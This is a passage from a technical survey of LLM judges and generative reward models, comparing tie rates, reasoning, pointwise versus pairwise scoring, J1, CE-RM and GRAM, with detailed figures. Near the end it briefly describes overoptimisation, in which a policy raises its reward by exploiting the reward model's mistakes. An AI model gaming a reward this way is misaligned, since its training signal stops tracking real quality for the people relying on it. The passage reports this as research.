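The mode, or most likely rating, does badly mainly because it often gives both responses the same score. Without reasoning, it tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean picked the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with the 50% credited for a tie.

By a rough calculation, nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode in this setting comes from pairs that the mode leaves tied. For Llama, a gain of 19 points on the 35% of pairs that are tied adds about 6.7 points to overall accuracy, out of a total advantage of 7.1. For GPT-4o, a gain of 22 points on the 17% that are tied adds about 3.7 points, out of 4.0.

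Declaring a firm winner in every tie would raise accuracy but slightly worsen squared error. A tie has a squared error of 0.25 whichever response people prefer. A firm winner has an error of 0 or 1, and on GPT-4o's tied pairs it would be wrong 28% of the time, for an average error of 0.28. The mean allows a graded preference instead, and with it GPT-4o's squared error on RewardBench fell from 0.118 to 0.102.

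Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a finer scale, with 99 points, but it reduced ties under the mode much less than one might expect. Llama's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. A likely explanation for GPT-4o is that it favours a few round numbers, so the extra points between them make little difference.

The finer scale did help when they rounded the mean to the nearest allowed score. Ties fell from 16% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 7% for Llama. On GPT-4o's remaining ties, the unrounded mean was right only 53% of the time, so rounding to 99 points had discarded almost no useful information. On the nine-point scale, the unrounded mean was right on 67% of ties, so the coarser rounding had hidden real preferences. Adding points to the scale helps only if the method of reading the score uses them.

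Ties are common in other judges as well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compares single ratings with GPT-4's preferences. On a 1–5 scale, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied 42.5% of pairs. For InternLM2.5-20B, the figures were 16.9% and 85.9%, with ties on 69% of pairs. Among the untied pairs, Llama agreed with GPT-4 about 87% of the time and InternLM about 55%. Counting ties as agreement makes the two judges look similar, although InternLM's ratings barely identify the better response. These figures don't directly measure agreement with human preferences.

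A yes/no verdict is the coarsest scale. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes sampled verdicts from its main comparison because they produce so many ties and lose most of the ranking information in the probability of "Yes". Its baseline is that probability, normalised over all the tokens that express either answer. The paper also checks the effect of a commercial API's limit of 20 log-probabilities per token. This limit can't omit much of a yes/no distribution, but on a 99-point scale it could cut off part of the distribution needed to calculate the mean.

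Fewer ties don't guarantee closer agreement with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ratings from a panel of 12 people with ratings from a panel of six language models. Agreement was strongest on a 0–5 scale and weakest on 0–10, with 0–100 in between. This result doesn't conflict with the tie rates, because the study measures agreement on ratings, and a judge can use a scale much as people do and still give the same number to two responses of different quality.

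### Where reasoning helps

In pairwise ranking, by contrast, reasoning made the small judges more accurate. On RewardBench, using the mean, it raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% for Llama, from 59.1% to 63.9% for Mistral, and from 48.8% to 69.7% for Prometheus. Reasoning narrowed Llama's distribution in this format too, so it can remove uncertainty from the verdict token and still improve the judgment. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses demands more of a judge, and that the benefit to a small model of working through the comparison often outweighs the information lost from the distribution.

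On MT-Bench, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4% with reasoning to 33.4% without it. A judge that always chose the first response would get about 50% after averaging both orders, so 33.4% means that Prometheus systematically favoured the wrong response. Loss of resolution can't cause that. A likelier cause is that the prompt required an immediate verdict from a model trained to write feedback first.

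Written reasoning didn't consistently help GPT-4o. In pairwise ranking with the mean, reasoning lowered its accuracy on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6% but raised it on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3%.

Scoring both responses instead of choosing between them removed most of the small judges' need for written reasoning. Without reasoning, Prometheus reached 70.8% on RewardBench and 80.9% on MT-Bench in pairwise scoring, compared with 48.8% and 33.4% in pairwise ranking. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that scoring each response separately works as an intermediate reasoning step. It also means the judge doesn't have to express the whole comparison in one token.

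The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from later models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench pairs, with thinking mode on and off. Averaged over the four categories, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%. The largest gains were on reasoning problems, from 77.1% to 96.1%, and on hard chat, from 60.1% to 78.8%. Thinking also raised the consistency of its verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped, from 83.4% to 91.3%. The extra computation was modest, at 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline.

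This differs sharply from Llama's pointwise results on RewardBench's reasoning category, where a brief explanation lowered the accuracy of the mean from 81.9% to 70.2%. Qwen3's thinking mode writes a longer analysis, but the judge also saw both responses, and the models are newer. A brief explanation may commit a judge to a verdict without enough reasoning to justify it.

Jayarao and colleagues measured accuracy and consistency from the verdicts their models wrote, which may make reasoning look somewhat better than it is. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's pairwise rankings on RewardBench, Llama scored 58.9% using the mode without reasoning. Adding reasoning raised this to 68.9%, but taking the mean instead, still without reasoning, raised it to 68.6%. Doing both gave 74.2%. A comparison based on written verdicts would show a ten-point gain from reasoning, although using the probabilities could have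 gained almost as much without it. It is unclear whether the mean would close any of the gap for Qwen3.

In the Qwen3 tests, the smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking on. The largest model scored 95.3% on safety with a written rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. Specific criteria may have been more useful there than unguided analysis.

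### Predicting disagreement among people

When people disagree about a response, a good judgment distribution should be wide. Two studies from 2026 test whether reasoning helps models predict this disagreement.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. Most of its tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They read the answer probabilities of seven reasoning models before and after a long reasoning trace. They measured accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human labels, which is zero when the two match.

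Divergence fell after reasoning in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This doesn't rule out a harmful collapse, because a distribution can move closer to human opinion while becoming far too confident. Suppose 80% of people choose A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.086. If reasoning raises that probability to 0.99, the divergence drops to about 0.058, even though the model now gives only 0.01 to the option that 20% of people chose. Divergence therefore doesn't measure how spread out the distribution is, and a lower value may mostly reflect a better first choice.

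Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the trace from that of the model reading it by giving each model traces written by the others. On MNLI, one of the three datasets, the source of the trace accounted for about 99% of the variation in average accuracy across combinations of trace and model, so the trace largely determined which answer came first. The reading model largely determined how the rest of the probability was distributed, accounting for 83.3% of the variation in divergence, compared with 8.7% for the trace.

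They also cut the traces short to see when this happened. On MNLI, the first half of the trace explained 4.3% of the variation in accuracy, the first nine-tenths explained 65.2%, and the full trace explained 99.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the late jump to the explicit conclusion that usually ends a trace. This agrees well with the masking experiment on image questions, where hiding the stated answer restored much of the final probability's usefulness. But the percentages describe differences between dataset averages, so they don't show that the trace determines 99% of individual answers.

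In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what share of people would choose each label. Their five datasets included HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. They compared conventional chat models, with and without written reasoning, to models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The main results use percentages that the models wrote in their answers, so they don't measure the width of a token distribution.

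Reasoning brought the conventional models' predictions closer to the human shares in 72% of the controlled comparisons on randomly chosen items. The models trained on checkable answers beat the conventional models in only 18% of comparisons where people were most divided. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the models trained on checkable answers usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the conventional models considered how people's backgrounds might differ.

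This result is weaker because Ni and colleagues' test on divided items favours predictions near 50%. They selected items where the minority share was between a third and a half, so always answering 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. On the HelpSteer2 items, without examples in the prompt, the average error was 27 points for conventional models without reasoning, 20 for conventional models with reasoning, and 24 for models trained on checkable answers. All three groups did worse than the constant guess, so the test can't show by itself that a model understands which responses divide people.

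Their other measure, the correlation between predicted and actual variance on randomly chosen items, comes closer to testing this. On HelpSteer2, the correlation was 0.143 for conventional models without reasoning, 0.177 for conventional models with reasoning, and 0.136 for the models trained on checkable answers. Reasoning helped the conventional models a little, but no approach was good at identifying the preference pairs on which people disagree.

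### Grading mathematics

Mathematical proofs can be judged by a more definite standard than tone or helpfulness, about which graders may legitimately disagree. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at ICLR 2026, compares five models' grades for competition mathematics with human grades. Reasoning without constraints often made the models' grades less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. With deliberately structured reasoning, their grades agreed with the human grades at least as well as without reasoning, and often better, especially for models optimised for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

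These results concern consistency and agreement with human grades, not the width of the judgment distribution or the spread of scores across solutions. The loss of consistency would be expected if free reasoning moved a judge's uncertainty into the choice of trace, but it could also arise if free-form traces applied different grading standards. Requiring each trace to check the same things might reduce the variation in either case, although the benefit the paper reports for structure is better agreement with human grades, not greater consistency.

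Comparing the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass was the most reliable approach in these tests. It ranked among the top three methods for all five models and correlated best with human grades for three of them. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and debate between models, did consistently worse than simpler ones. A reference solution gives the judge a fixed standard for every student, which a reward model seldom has when it grades open-ended chat.

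## The J1 judges: absolute scores against pairwise comparison

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared scoring formats without training the judges further. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges for both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison on the same preference pairs, which makes the comparison fairer.

The judges start from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and write a reasoning trace before each judgment. They are trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 chat prompts, the rejected response is a language model's answer to an altered version of the instruction. For 5,000 maths problems, it is a response that reaches the wrong answer. Because the rejected response in each pair is known, a script can check whether the judge's verdict matches the label, and GRPO trains the judge on the result. The labels don't record how much worse the rejected response is.

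### What earns a reward

Whitehouse and colleagues used four formats. In each one the judge earns 1 or 0.

| Format | Output after the trace | Condition for earning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise with verdict | "A" or "B" | The verdict names the preferred response |
| Pairwise with scores | Two scores | The preferred response has the higher score |
| Pairwise with scores and verdict | Two scores, then "A" or "B" | The verdict is right, whatever the scores |
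| Pointwise | One score per call | The preferred response has the higher score |

A stricter version of the first rule gives 1 only if the verdict is right in both orders. In the pointwise format, the judge scores the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ in separate calls, and a script compares the results:

$$R = \mathbb{1}\left[s(x, y_w) > s(x, y_l)\right]$$

The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place. It earns a reward of 1 for scoring the better response higher, whether the scores are 7.0 and 6.9 or 9.0 and 4.0. If it gives the better response 6.9 and the worse one 7.0, it earns 0. The reward doesn't depend on how much better one response actually is.

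The gap still matters indirectly, because scores vary from one trace to the next. Suppose each score varies normally around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The preferred response then scores higher 53% of the time if the two averages are 0.1 points apart, 76% if they are 1 point apart, and 98% if they are 3 points apart. Widening the gap further adds almost no reward. Training therefore favours gaps that are large compared with the noise, which the judge can achieve by spreading its scores or by scoring more consistently.

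The rule has two other side effects. A tie doesn't match the label, so it presumably earns 0, while scoring one response higher at random earns 0.5 on average. So training favours unequal scores even when the judge can't tell the responses apart. The two traces also share one reward, so if the judge gives the better response a sensible 7 and the worse one a mistaken 8, both traces earn 0.

### Ties and reversed verdicts

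Whitehouse and colleagues compared the formats on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs of answers to checkable questions, and JudgeBench, which has 350 harder pairs. In the table below, "right" means a pairwise judge picked the better response in both orders, or a pointwise judge gave it a strictly higher score. "Undecided" means the pairwise verdict changed with the order, or the pointwise scores tied. All figures are percentages.

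| Judge | PPE, right | PPE, undecided | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 8B, pairwise | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1 8B, pairwise | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, both-orders reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Untrained Llama 8B, pointwise | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
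| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judges do better on this strict measure, but the measure is harder for pairwise judges. A pairwise judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that gave random scores without ties would be right 50% of the time.

Most of the difference disappears if ties get half credit and pairwise accuracy is averaged over the two response orders. On PPE Correctness, the small pointwise judge then gets 58.5% and the small pairwise judge with the both-orders reward gets 58.3%. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge leads by about 3 points at the smaller size and trails by 2 to 3 at the larger, but with 350 pairs, chance could easily produce differences like these. The two formats therefore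 seem about equally good at finding the better response. On close pairs where they fail, the pairwise judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, while the pointwise judge gives both responses the same score.

Pointwise training raised the small judge's strict accuracy on PPE Correctness by 10.9 points, but by only about 3 points when ties get half credit. The remaining gain of roughly 8 points comes from having fewer ties, and breaking those ties at random would be expected to raise strict accuracy by the same amount.

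Even after training, the judges used their 101-score scale coarsely. The small judge tied about as often as a judge that picked independently and evenly among 11 scores, which would tie on about 9% of pairs. The larger judge was more accurate but tied more often.

Averaging scores over several traces breaks many of these ties. With 32 traces per response, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge's score on PPE Correctness rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. Voting over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge's score by only 0.8 points, to 73.7%. Breaking ties at random could account for up to 7 points of the pointwise gain, but the remaining 3 points mean that the averages contained information a single score lacked.

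On PPE Preference, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, the large pointwise judge scored 50.6% with one trace and 65.1% with 32. The judge does well on checkable questions, so it probably isn't guessing on chat, and the 50.6% may reflect many ties. Whitehouse and colleagues don't give the tie rate for this set. Over both parts of PPE, averaging over traces reduced the pairwise judge's lead from 11.8 points to 0.4, using 64 traces per pair for the pointwise judge and 32 for the pairwise judge.

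### Larger gaps, fewer values

Whitehouse and colleagues also plotted the scores that the small judges gave on PPE Correctness. The pairwise judge's scores were more clustered on a few values than the pointwise judge's, but the gaps between chosen and rejected responses were larger. Whitehouse and colleagues explain that the pairwise judge contrasts the two responses directly, while the pointwise judge sees only one at a time and has more difficulty learning fine comparisons.

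Both judges were trained with a rule that rewarded only the correct order of scores, so the pairwise judge got no extra reward for a wide gap. The gap is probably wide because one trace produces both scores. Once the trace has concluded that A is better, the judge can restate that conclusion with scores such as 8 and 4, much as a verdict token restates it with a probability near 1. The gap would then reflect the trace's conclusion more than the difference in quality.

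A larger average gap improves resolution only if the average grows by a larger factor than the standard deviation. Suppose a pointwise judge's gaps average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a pairwise judge's gaps average 2 with a standard deviation of 4. If the gaps are normally distributed, both judges put the better response first 69% of the time. The pairwise judge's scale is only stretched, so its mistakes are also four times as large. GRPO would cancel a uniform stretch.

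The accuracy figures suggest that the pairwise judge exaggerates the contrast between responses. The small pairwise judge with scores got 59.7% on PPE Correctness, only slightly more than the pointwise judge's 58.5% with half credit for ties. Asking for scores instead of a verdict didn't help much, since the verdict-only judge got 59.2%. If the larger score gaps came from much sharper discrimination, accuracy should have risen more.

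This doesn't settle whether the score gap tracks how much better one answer is, because PPE Correctness only labels one answer right and the other wrong. Pairs with graded margins, such as HelpSteer3's, would allow a proper test.

### Rewarding the gap directly

An obvious way to make the gap meaningful is to reward it. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a reward model for generated and edited images. The 9-billion-parameter model writes a checklist for each case, answers each item yes or no, and then gives a single image a score from 0 to 10. It trains on pairs of images but scores each one without seeing the other.

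Their first attempt used a Bradley–Terry-style reward. For each pair of images the model writes several evaluations of each, and evaluation $i$ of the preferred image earns the average, over evaluations $j$ of the rejected one, of

$$M_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i^+ - s_j^- - m}{\tau}\right)$$

where $m$ is a margin and $\tau$ a temperature. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, gaps of 1, 3 and 8 points earn 0.73, 0.95 and 0.9997. A wider gap always earns more, so the scores of preferred images climbed towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images fell towards the bottom. Bai and colleagues call this score polarisation.

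The extra reward for going from 3 points to 8 is tiny, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the difference can still produce a full-sized update.

Their remedy stops rewarding the gap once it exceeds a fixed margin. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average scores of the preferred and rejected images. An evaluation with score $s$ then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[s - \mu^- > m] & \text{for the preferred image} \\ \mathbb{1}[\mu^+ - s > m] & \text{for the rejected image} \end{cases}$$

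Once every evaluation passes, all of them receive a reward of 1 and the preference reward stops pushing the scores apart. With $m = 0$, this is close to J1's rule, except that each evaluation is compared with the other image's average score instead of a single score, and is rewarded separately. Bai and colleagues used $m = 0$ for editing and $m = 0.05$, on a normalised scale, for generation.

This avoids polarisation but doesn't teach the model how large a gap should be, because within each task the same margin applies to images that are almost equal and to images that are far apart. Bai and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the difficulty of the pair, which would give the model some information about margins during training. Their evidence for the remedy is a plot of the two score distributions, and they give no accuracy figures for the Bradley–Terry version.

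Training reduced the share of tied pairs from 40.9% to 12.2% on one image-generation benchmark and from 56.6% to 20.7% on another. The trained model's accuracy was 71.2% and 67.9% excluding ties, and 68.4% and 63.9% with half credit for ties. Excluding ties removes the close pairs, so the first two accuracy figures are a poor measure of fine resolution.

Preserving more of the spread of rewards did not clearly produce a better policy either. When Bai and colleagues used their model to train an image editor, the standard deviation of rewards within a group fell by 14.9% over 300 steps, compared with 50.5% for a rival 72-billion-parameter reward model. Yet the two editors performed almost equally well. They scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark, and the editor trained with the rival model did slightly better on the Chinese half of another.

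### What each format can resolve

A pairwise judge can detect differences that a pointwise judge misses. If two proofs match except for one sign, comparing them exposes the line where they differ, whereas a judge that scores them separately may give both an 8. J1's results weakly support this idea. The large pairwise judge was right on about 78% of the PPE Correctness pairs it decided, and the large pointwise judge was right on about 75% of the pairs it decided. But the pairwise judge decided fewer pairs, and those were probably easier.

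A pairwise judge's choice can also depend on the order of the responses. Bai and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3.5-9B choose between edited images, showing it each pair in both orders. Its accuracy was almost the same in each order (51.3% and 51.5%), but it changed its choice on 54.7% of the pairs, where two independent coin tosses would disagree on 50%. A model with 72 billion parameters still changed its choice on 25.5%. A pointwise judge can't have this problem because it sees only one response at a time.

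Pairwise judging needs increasingly more compute than pointwise scoring as groups grow. Bai and colleagues trained several image models with groups of 24. Scoring a group that size takes 24 pointwise calls, while comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 in both orders. J1's pointwise traces are also shorter, at 300 to 400 tokens against about 500 for pairwise traces, so judging a group of 24 would take roughly 8,000 tokens of reasoning pointwise and 138,000 with each pair compared once. Comparing only some pairs takes fewer calls, but then a response's reward depends on which other responses it is compared with (a later section covers ways of turning comparisons into group rewards).

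A pairwise judge's scores also depend on which responses it compares. Whitehouse and colleagues say that such scores could help to rank several responses. But a judge might give the same response 8 beside a weak response and 5 beside a strong one, in which case the two scores aren't on a common scale. Pointwise scores avoid this problem only if the judge applies the same standard in every call, which isn't guaranteed when it writes a new analysis each time.

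### One set of criteria for every response

A judge that invents criteria separately for each response may mark one essay on originality and the next on grammar. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *CE-RM*. Their 4-billion-parameter judge writes the criteria from the prompt before seeing any response, then scores every response against the same list.

They first tested the idea by prompting a larger model, Qwen3-Max. Judging all responses to a prompt by the same criteria, instead of writing separate criteria for each, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 on one with four and 1.5 on one with six. The gain would grow like this if comparability mattered more in larger groups, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and content.

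Hu and colleagues' judge scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In preliminary tests, they found that scores in steps of 0.1 often did not match the evidence in the analysis. J1 used the finer scale, but its tie rates suggest that it made little use of most of the extra values.

Training again uses only the order of the scores, but it compares scores from several evaluations of each response. Suppose that under one set of criteria the judge gives the preferred response 7.5 and 6, and the rejected response 6.5 and 5. Three of the four possible comparisons are in the right order, so the criteria get a credit of 0.75. The 7.5 gets 1 because it is higher than both of the rejected response's scores, and the 6 gets 0.5 because it is higher than only one. This gives more precise credit than J1's single comparison and favours criteria that lead to the same order every time.

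Hu and colleagues then measured how much a response's score varied over four samples, first with the criteria fixed and then with new criteria each time. The figures are averages over three benchmarks.

| Judge | Variance, same criteria | Variance, new criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0.621 | 1.423 | 72.8% |
| After supervised training | 0.482 | 0.893 | 76.5% |
| Final judge, criteria from the supervised model | 0.227 | 0.515 | 80.0% |
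| Final judge, its own criteria | 0.181 | 0.441 | 81.1% |

For the final judge, the standard deviation is about 0.43 points with fixed criteria and 0.66 with new ones. Suppose two responses deserve scores half a point apart and the noise is normal. Scoring each response once would then rank them correctly about 70% of the time with separate criteria and about 80% with shared criteria. The 80% figure assumes that a strict list lowers both scores equally. In practice it may lower one score more than the other, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

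In the table, more of the improvement comes from the scoring than from the criteria, although Hu and colleagues emphasise training the criteria. Changing only the evaluator cut the fixed-criteria variance from 0.482 to 0.227 and added 3.5 points of accuracy. Better criteria then added another 1.1 points. Some of the earlier drop in variance also comes from the choice of data, since the supervised examples used whichever criteria gave the steadiest scores.

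Low variance alone wouldn't show good resolution, because a judge that gave every response a 7 would have zero variance but couldn't tell good responses from bad ones. Accuracy rose at the same time, which rules out that kind of collapse. The table doesn't report the spread of scores across different responses, which is needed to determine how many levels of quality the judge can separate.

The reinforcement learning results are more persuasive. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. With groups of eight, its score rose from 66.5 to 77.6 using the judge with shared criteria, and to 72.1 using a similarly trained judge without them. On a separate creative-writing test, the scores were 49.1 and 39.9 respectively. These differences are well outside the reported intervals of about 2 points either way, but they combine the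 effects of comparability and accuracy. Hu and colleagues also blame pairwise judging for poor results in reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a policy with a pairwise judge.

### Reasoning and pointwise image scores

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "visual reasoning" to mean recognising which objects an image contains, where they are and how many there are. Its main finding is that training on human preferences erodes this ability, and that adding pairs with one image and two captions largely preserves it. Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether reasoning improves or harms pointwise scores.

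The closest comparison is between UnifiedReward, which writes an integer rating, and UnifiedReward-Think, which writes a long reasoning trace first. UnifiedReward scored 60.0% on human preferences between images and averaged 77.2% on the tests of visual understanding, while UnifiedReward-Think scored 53.6% and 69.6%. The drop could come entirely from the change of format rather than from the reasoning, because UnifiedReward-Think had learned only to choose between two images, and Su and colleagues prompted it to rate a single image. If so, a judge trained on comparisons doesn't automatically acquire a usable absolute scale.

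In another experiment relevant to saturation, Su and colleagues asked a 2-billion-parameter model, which writes no reasoning trace, whether an image was a good match for its prompt. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score and trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between two such probabilities. It kept more of its visual understanding than a model with a numerical output layer, but predicted human preferences about 2 points less accurately. They attribute the lower accuracy to the limits that the method places on fitting preferences.

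The loss itself imposes one such limit. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model can never predict that more than 73% of people will prefer one image. If more than 73% do, the loss is lowest when that image's probability is 1 and the other's is 0. The objective therefore pushes scores towards saturation even when the model doesn't reason before judging. Applying the same loss to the log-odds of "Yes" would remove the cap, since log-odds can differ by any amount.

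## GRAM and CAMEL: reading the preference before any reasoning

If a reasoning trace settles the verdict before the model states it, one remedy is to read the model's preference before any reasoning. GRAM, a pairwise reward model from June 2025, doesn't reason at all. It reads a prompt and two responses, then predicts "A" or "B" as the next token. CAMEL, from February 2026, starts with the same kind of token but writes an analysis when the token's probability isn't extreme enough. In both cases, no trace influences the first token's probability, but the model has to produce it without checking anything.

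### How GRAM learns to compare

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters in two stages, using 400,000 examples from a preference dataset called Unified-Feedback. The first stage ignores the preference labels. The model learns to write both responses, one after the other, from the prompt alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_a,y_b)}\left[\log \pi_\phi([y_a, y_b] \mid x)\right]$$

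The first stage trains the model to produce varied answers to a prompt, which is meant to make it better at comparing them. This stage needs no annotators, so it can use far more data than the second, which trains the model to predict the label token.

To score a response $y$, GRAM compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the probabilities that $y$ wins:

$$r(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_\phi(\text{B} \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}, y)\right]$$

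The choice of reference affects resolution. Suppose four responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. Against a weak reference with a score of 0, their winning probabilities are 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which looks like saturation even without reasoning. Against a reference with a score of 4.5, they are 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82. In reinforcement learning, GRAM's reference is the policy's own greedy response, which should usually be close in quality to the responses being scored. This closeness may help prevent saturation as much as the absence of reasoning does.

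### Label smoothing and the Bradley–Terry loss

Ordinary training tells the model that the right label has probability 1. Label smoothing lowers that target to $1-\varepsilon$ and gives the remaining $\varepsilon$ to the wrong label. Wang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If A is the right label and $d = Z_A - Z_B$ is the gap between the logits of the two tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ls}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-d)$$

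Since $\ln\sigma(-d) = \ln\sigma(d) - d$, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ls}} = -\ln\sigma(d) + \varepsilon d$$

The first term has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises a large gap. Wang and colleagues therefore describe GRAM's training as optimising a regularised pairwise ranking loss, which links generative reward models to discriminative ones.

The algebra is right, but it connects GRAM to the Bradley–Terry model only loosely. Any two-way choice between logits gives the first term, with or without smoothing. In a Bradley–Terry model, each response also has its own score, so the gap between responses 1 and 3 must equal the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3. GRAM computes $d$ from both responses together, so its gaps need not add up this way.

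Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows. With smoothing, the slope is $\sigma(d) - 1 + \varepsilon$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 1 - \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9, where the log-odds are $d = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The loss is 0.325 at $d = 2.2$ and 0.507 at $d = 5$, so training lowers $d$ when the model is overconfident.

Label smoothing caps the extremes without separating the confident cases from one another. Suppose 55% of people would prefer A in one training pair and 95% would in another. If the annotator chose A both times and the model memorises the labels, it gives both pairs 0.9 instead of nearly 1. Similarly, smoothing applied to a verdict token that follows a reasoning trace would still leave two peaks, moved to about 0.1 and 0.9.

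A model that learns the true preference shares does better, but smoothing isn't the reason. If a fraction $q$ of people prefer A, label smoothing makes the optimal prediction $0.1 + 0.8q$, so shares of 55% and 95% become 0.54 and 0.86. Shares of 99% and 99.9% become 0.892 and 0.899, and the gap between their log-odds shrinks from 2.3 to less than 0.1. Because smoothing only shifts and rescales the probabilities, GRPO's group normalisation would cancel it exactly. GRAM's reinforcement learning runs used PPO with rewards standardised by the mean and variance of the last 1,000 scores, which would cancel most of it. Any benefit to the policy therefore has to come from the reward model overfitting less.

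Smoothing can also damage the ranking of predictions by confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on a mixture of photographs and sketches. Among the most confident 10% of predictions, about 1.8% were wrong without smoothing, 5.2% with a smoothing factor of 0.1 and 10.0% with 0.3. They argue that smoothing lowers the top logit more when the prediction is likely to be right, so confident mistakes rise in the ranking. They repaired much of the damage by dividing the logits by their overall size. That repair would fail with only two verdict tokens, because centring the logits leaves $+d/2$ and $-d/2$, and dividing by their size gives the same number for every pair. Nobody has shown that reward models suffer the same damage, but it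 would matter for any method that relies on the verdict token's confidence.

### GRAM's results

The table compares 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same preference data. The first two columns give accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources. The last column gives the AlpacaEval2 win rate, judged by GPT-4, of a policy trained with each reward model. The policy's win rate before this training was 4.56%.

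| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | Policy win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, regularised | 72.7% | 77.4% | 5.32% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 6.75% |
| Generative, frozen embeddings | 65.4% | 82.6% | 8.01% |
| Generative, label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 8.82% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 12.63% |

The discriminative model scored highest on familiar data and lowest on the rest. GRAM's lead on RewardBench comes more from the first training stage than from smoothing. Removing that stage lowered the score by 3.9 points, while removing smoothing from the 3-billion-parameter version lowered it by 1.5. An open pairwise model also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama beat GRAM with 90.4%, though GRAM reached 91.6% with more fine-tuning data.

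Smoothing may improve something that ranking accuracy doesn't measure. In one comparison, the smoothed model was 1.9 points less accurate on RewardBench than the one with frozen embeddings, but the policy trained with it had a slightly higher win rate. However, the table of win rates has no error margins, and the two win rates were almost equal after correction for answer length, at 7.94% and 7.82%.

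GRAM was also more resistant to overoptimisation, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. When policies were trained with GRAM, the reward rose along with the score from a separate "oracle" model, which had been trained on preferences closer to the test data. With the other reward models, the oracle score began to fall early in training while the reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues suggest that measuring how much a response improves on a reference gives a better reward than measuring its quality alone. They don't report the distribution of GRAM's probabilities, so it's unclear whether better resolution explains its success. In the off-the-shelf judges, skipping the reasoning widened the judgment distribution, but GPT-4o was nearly saturated in pairwise ranking even without reasoning.

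### GRAM-R² adds the reasoning

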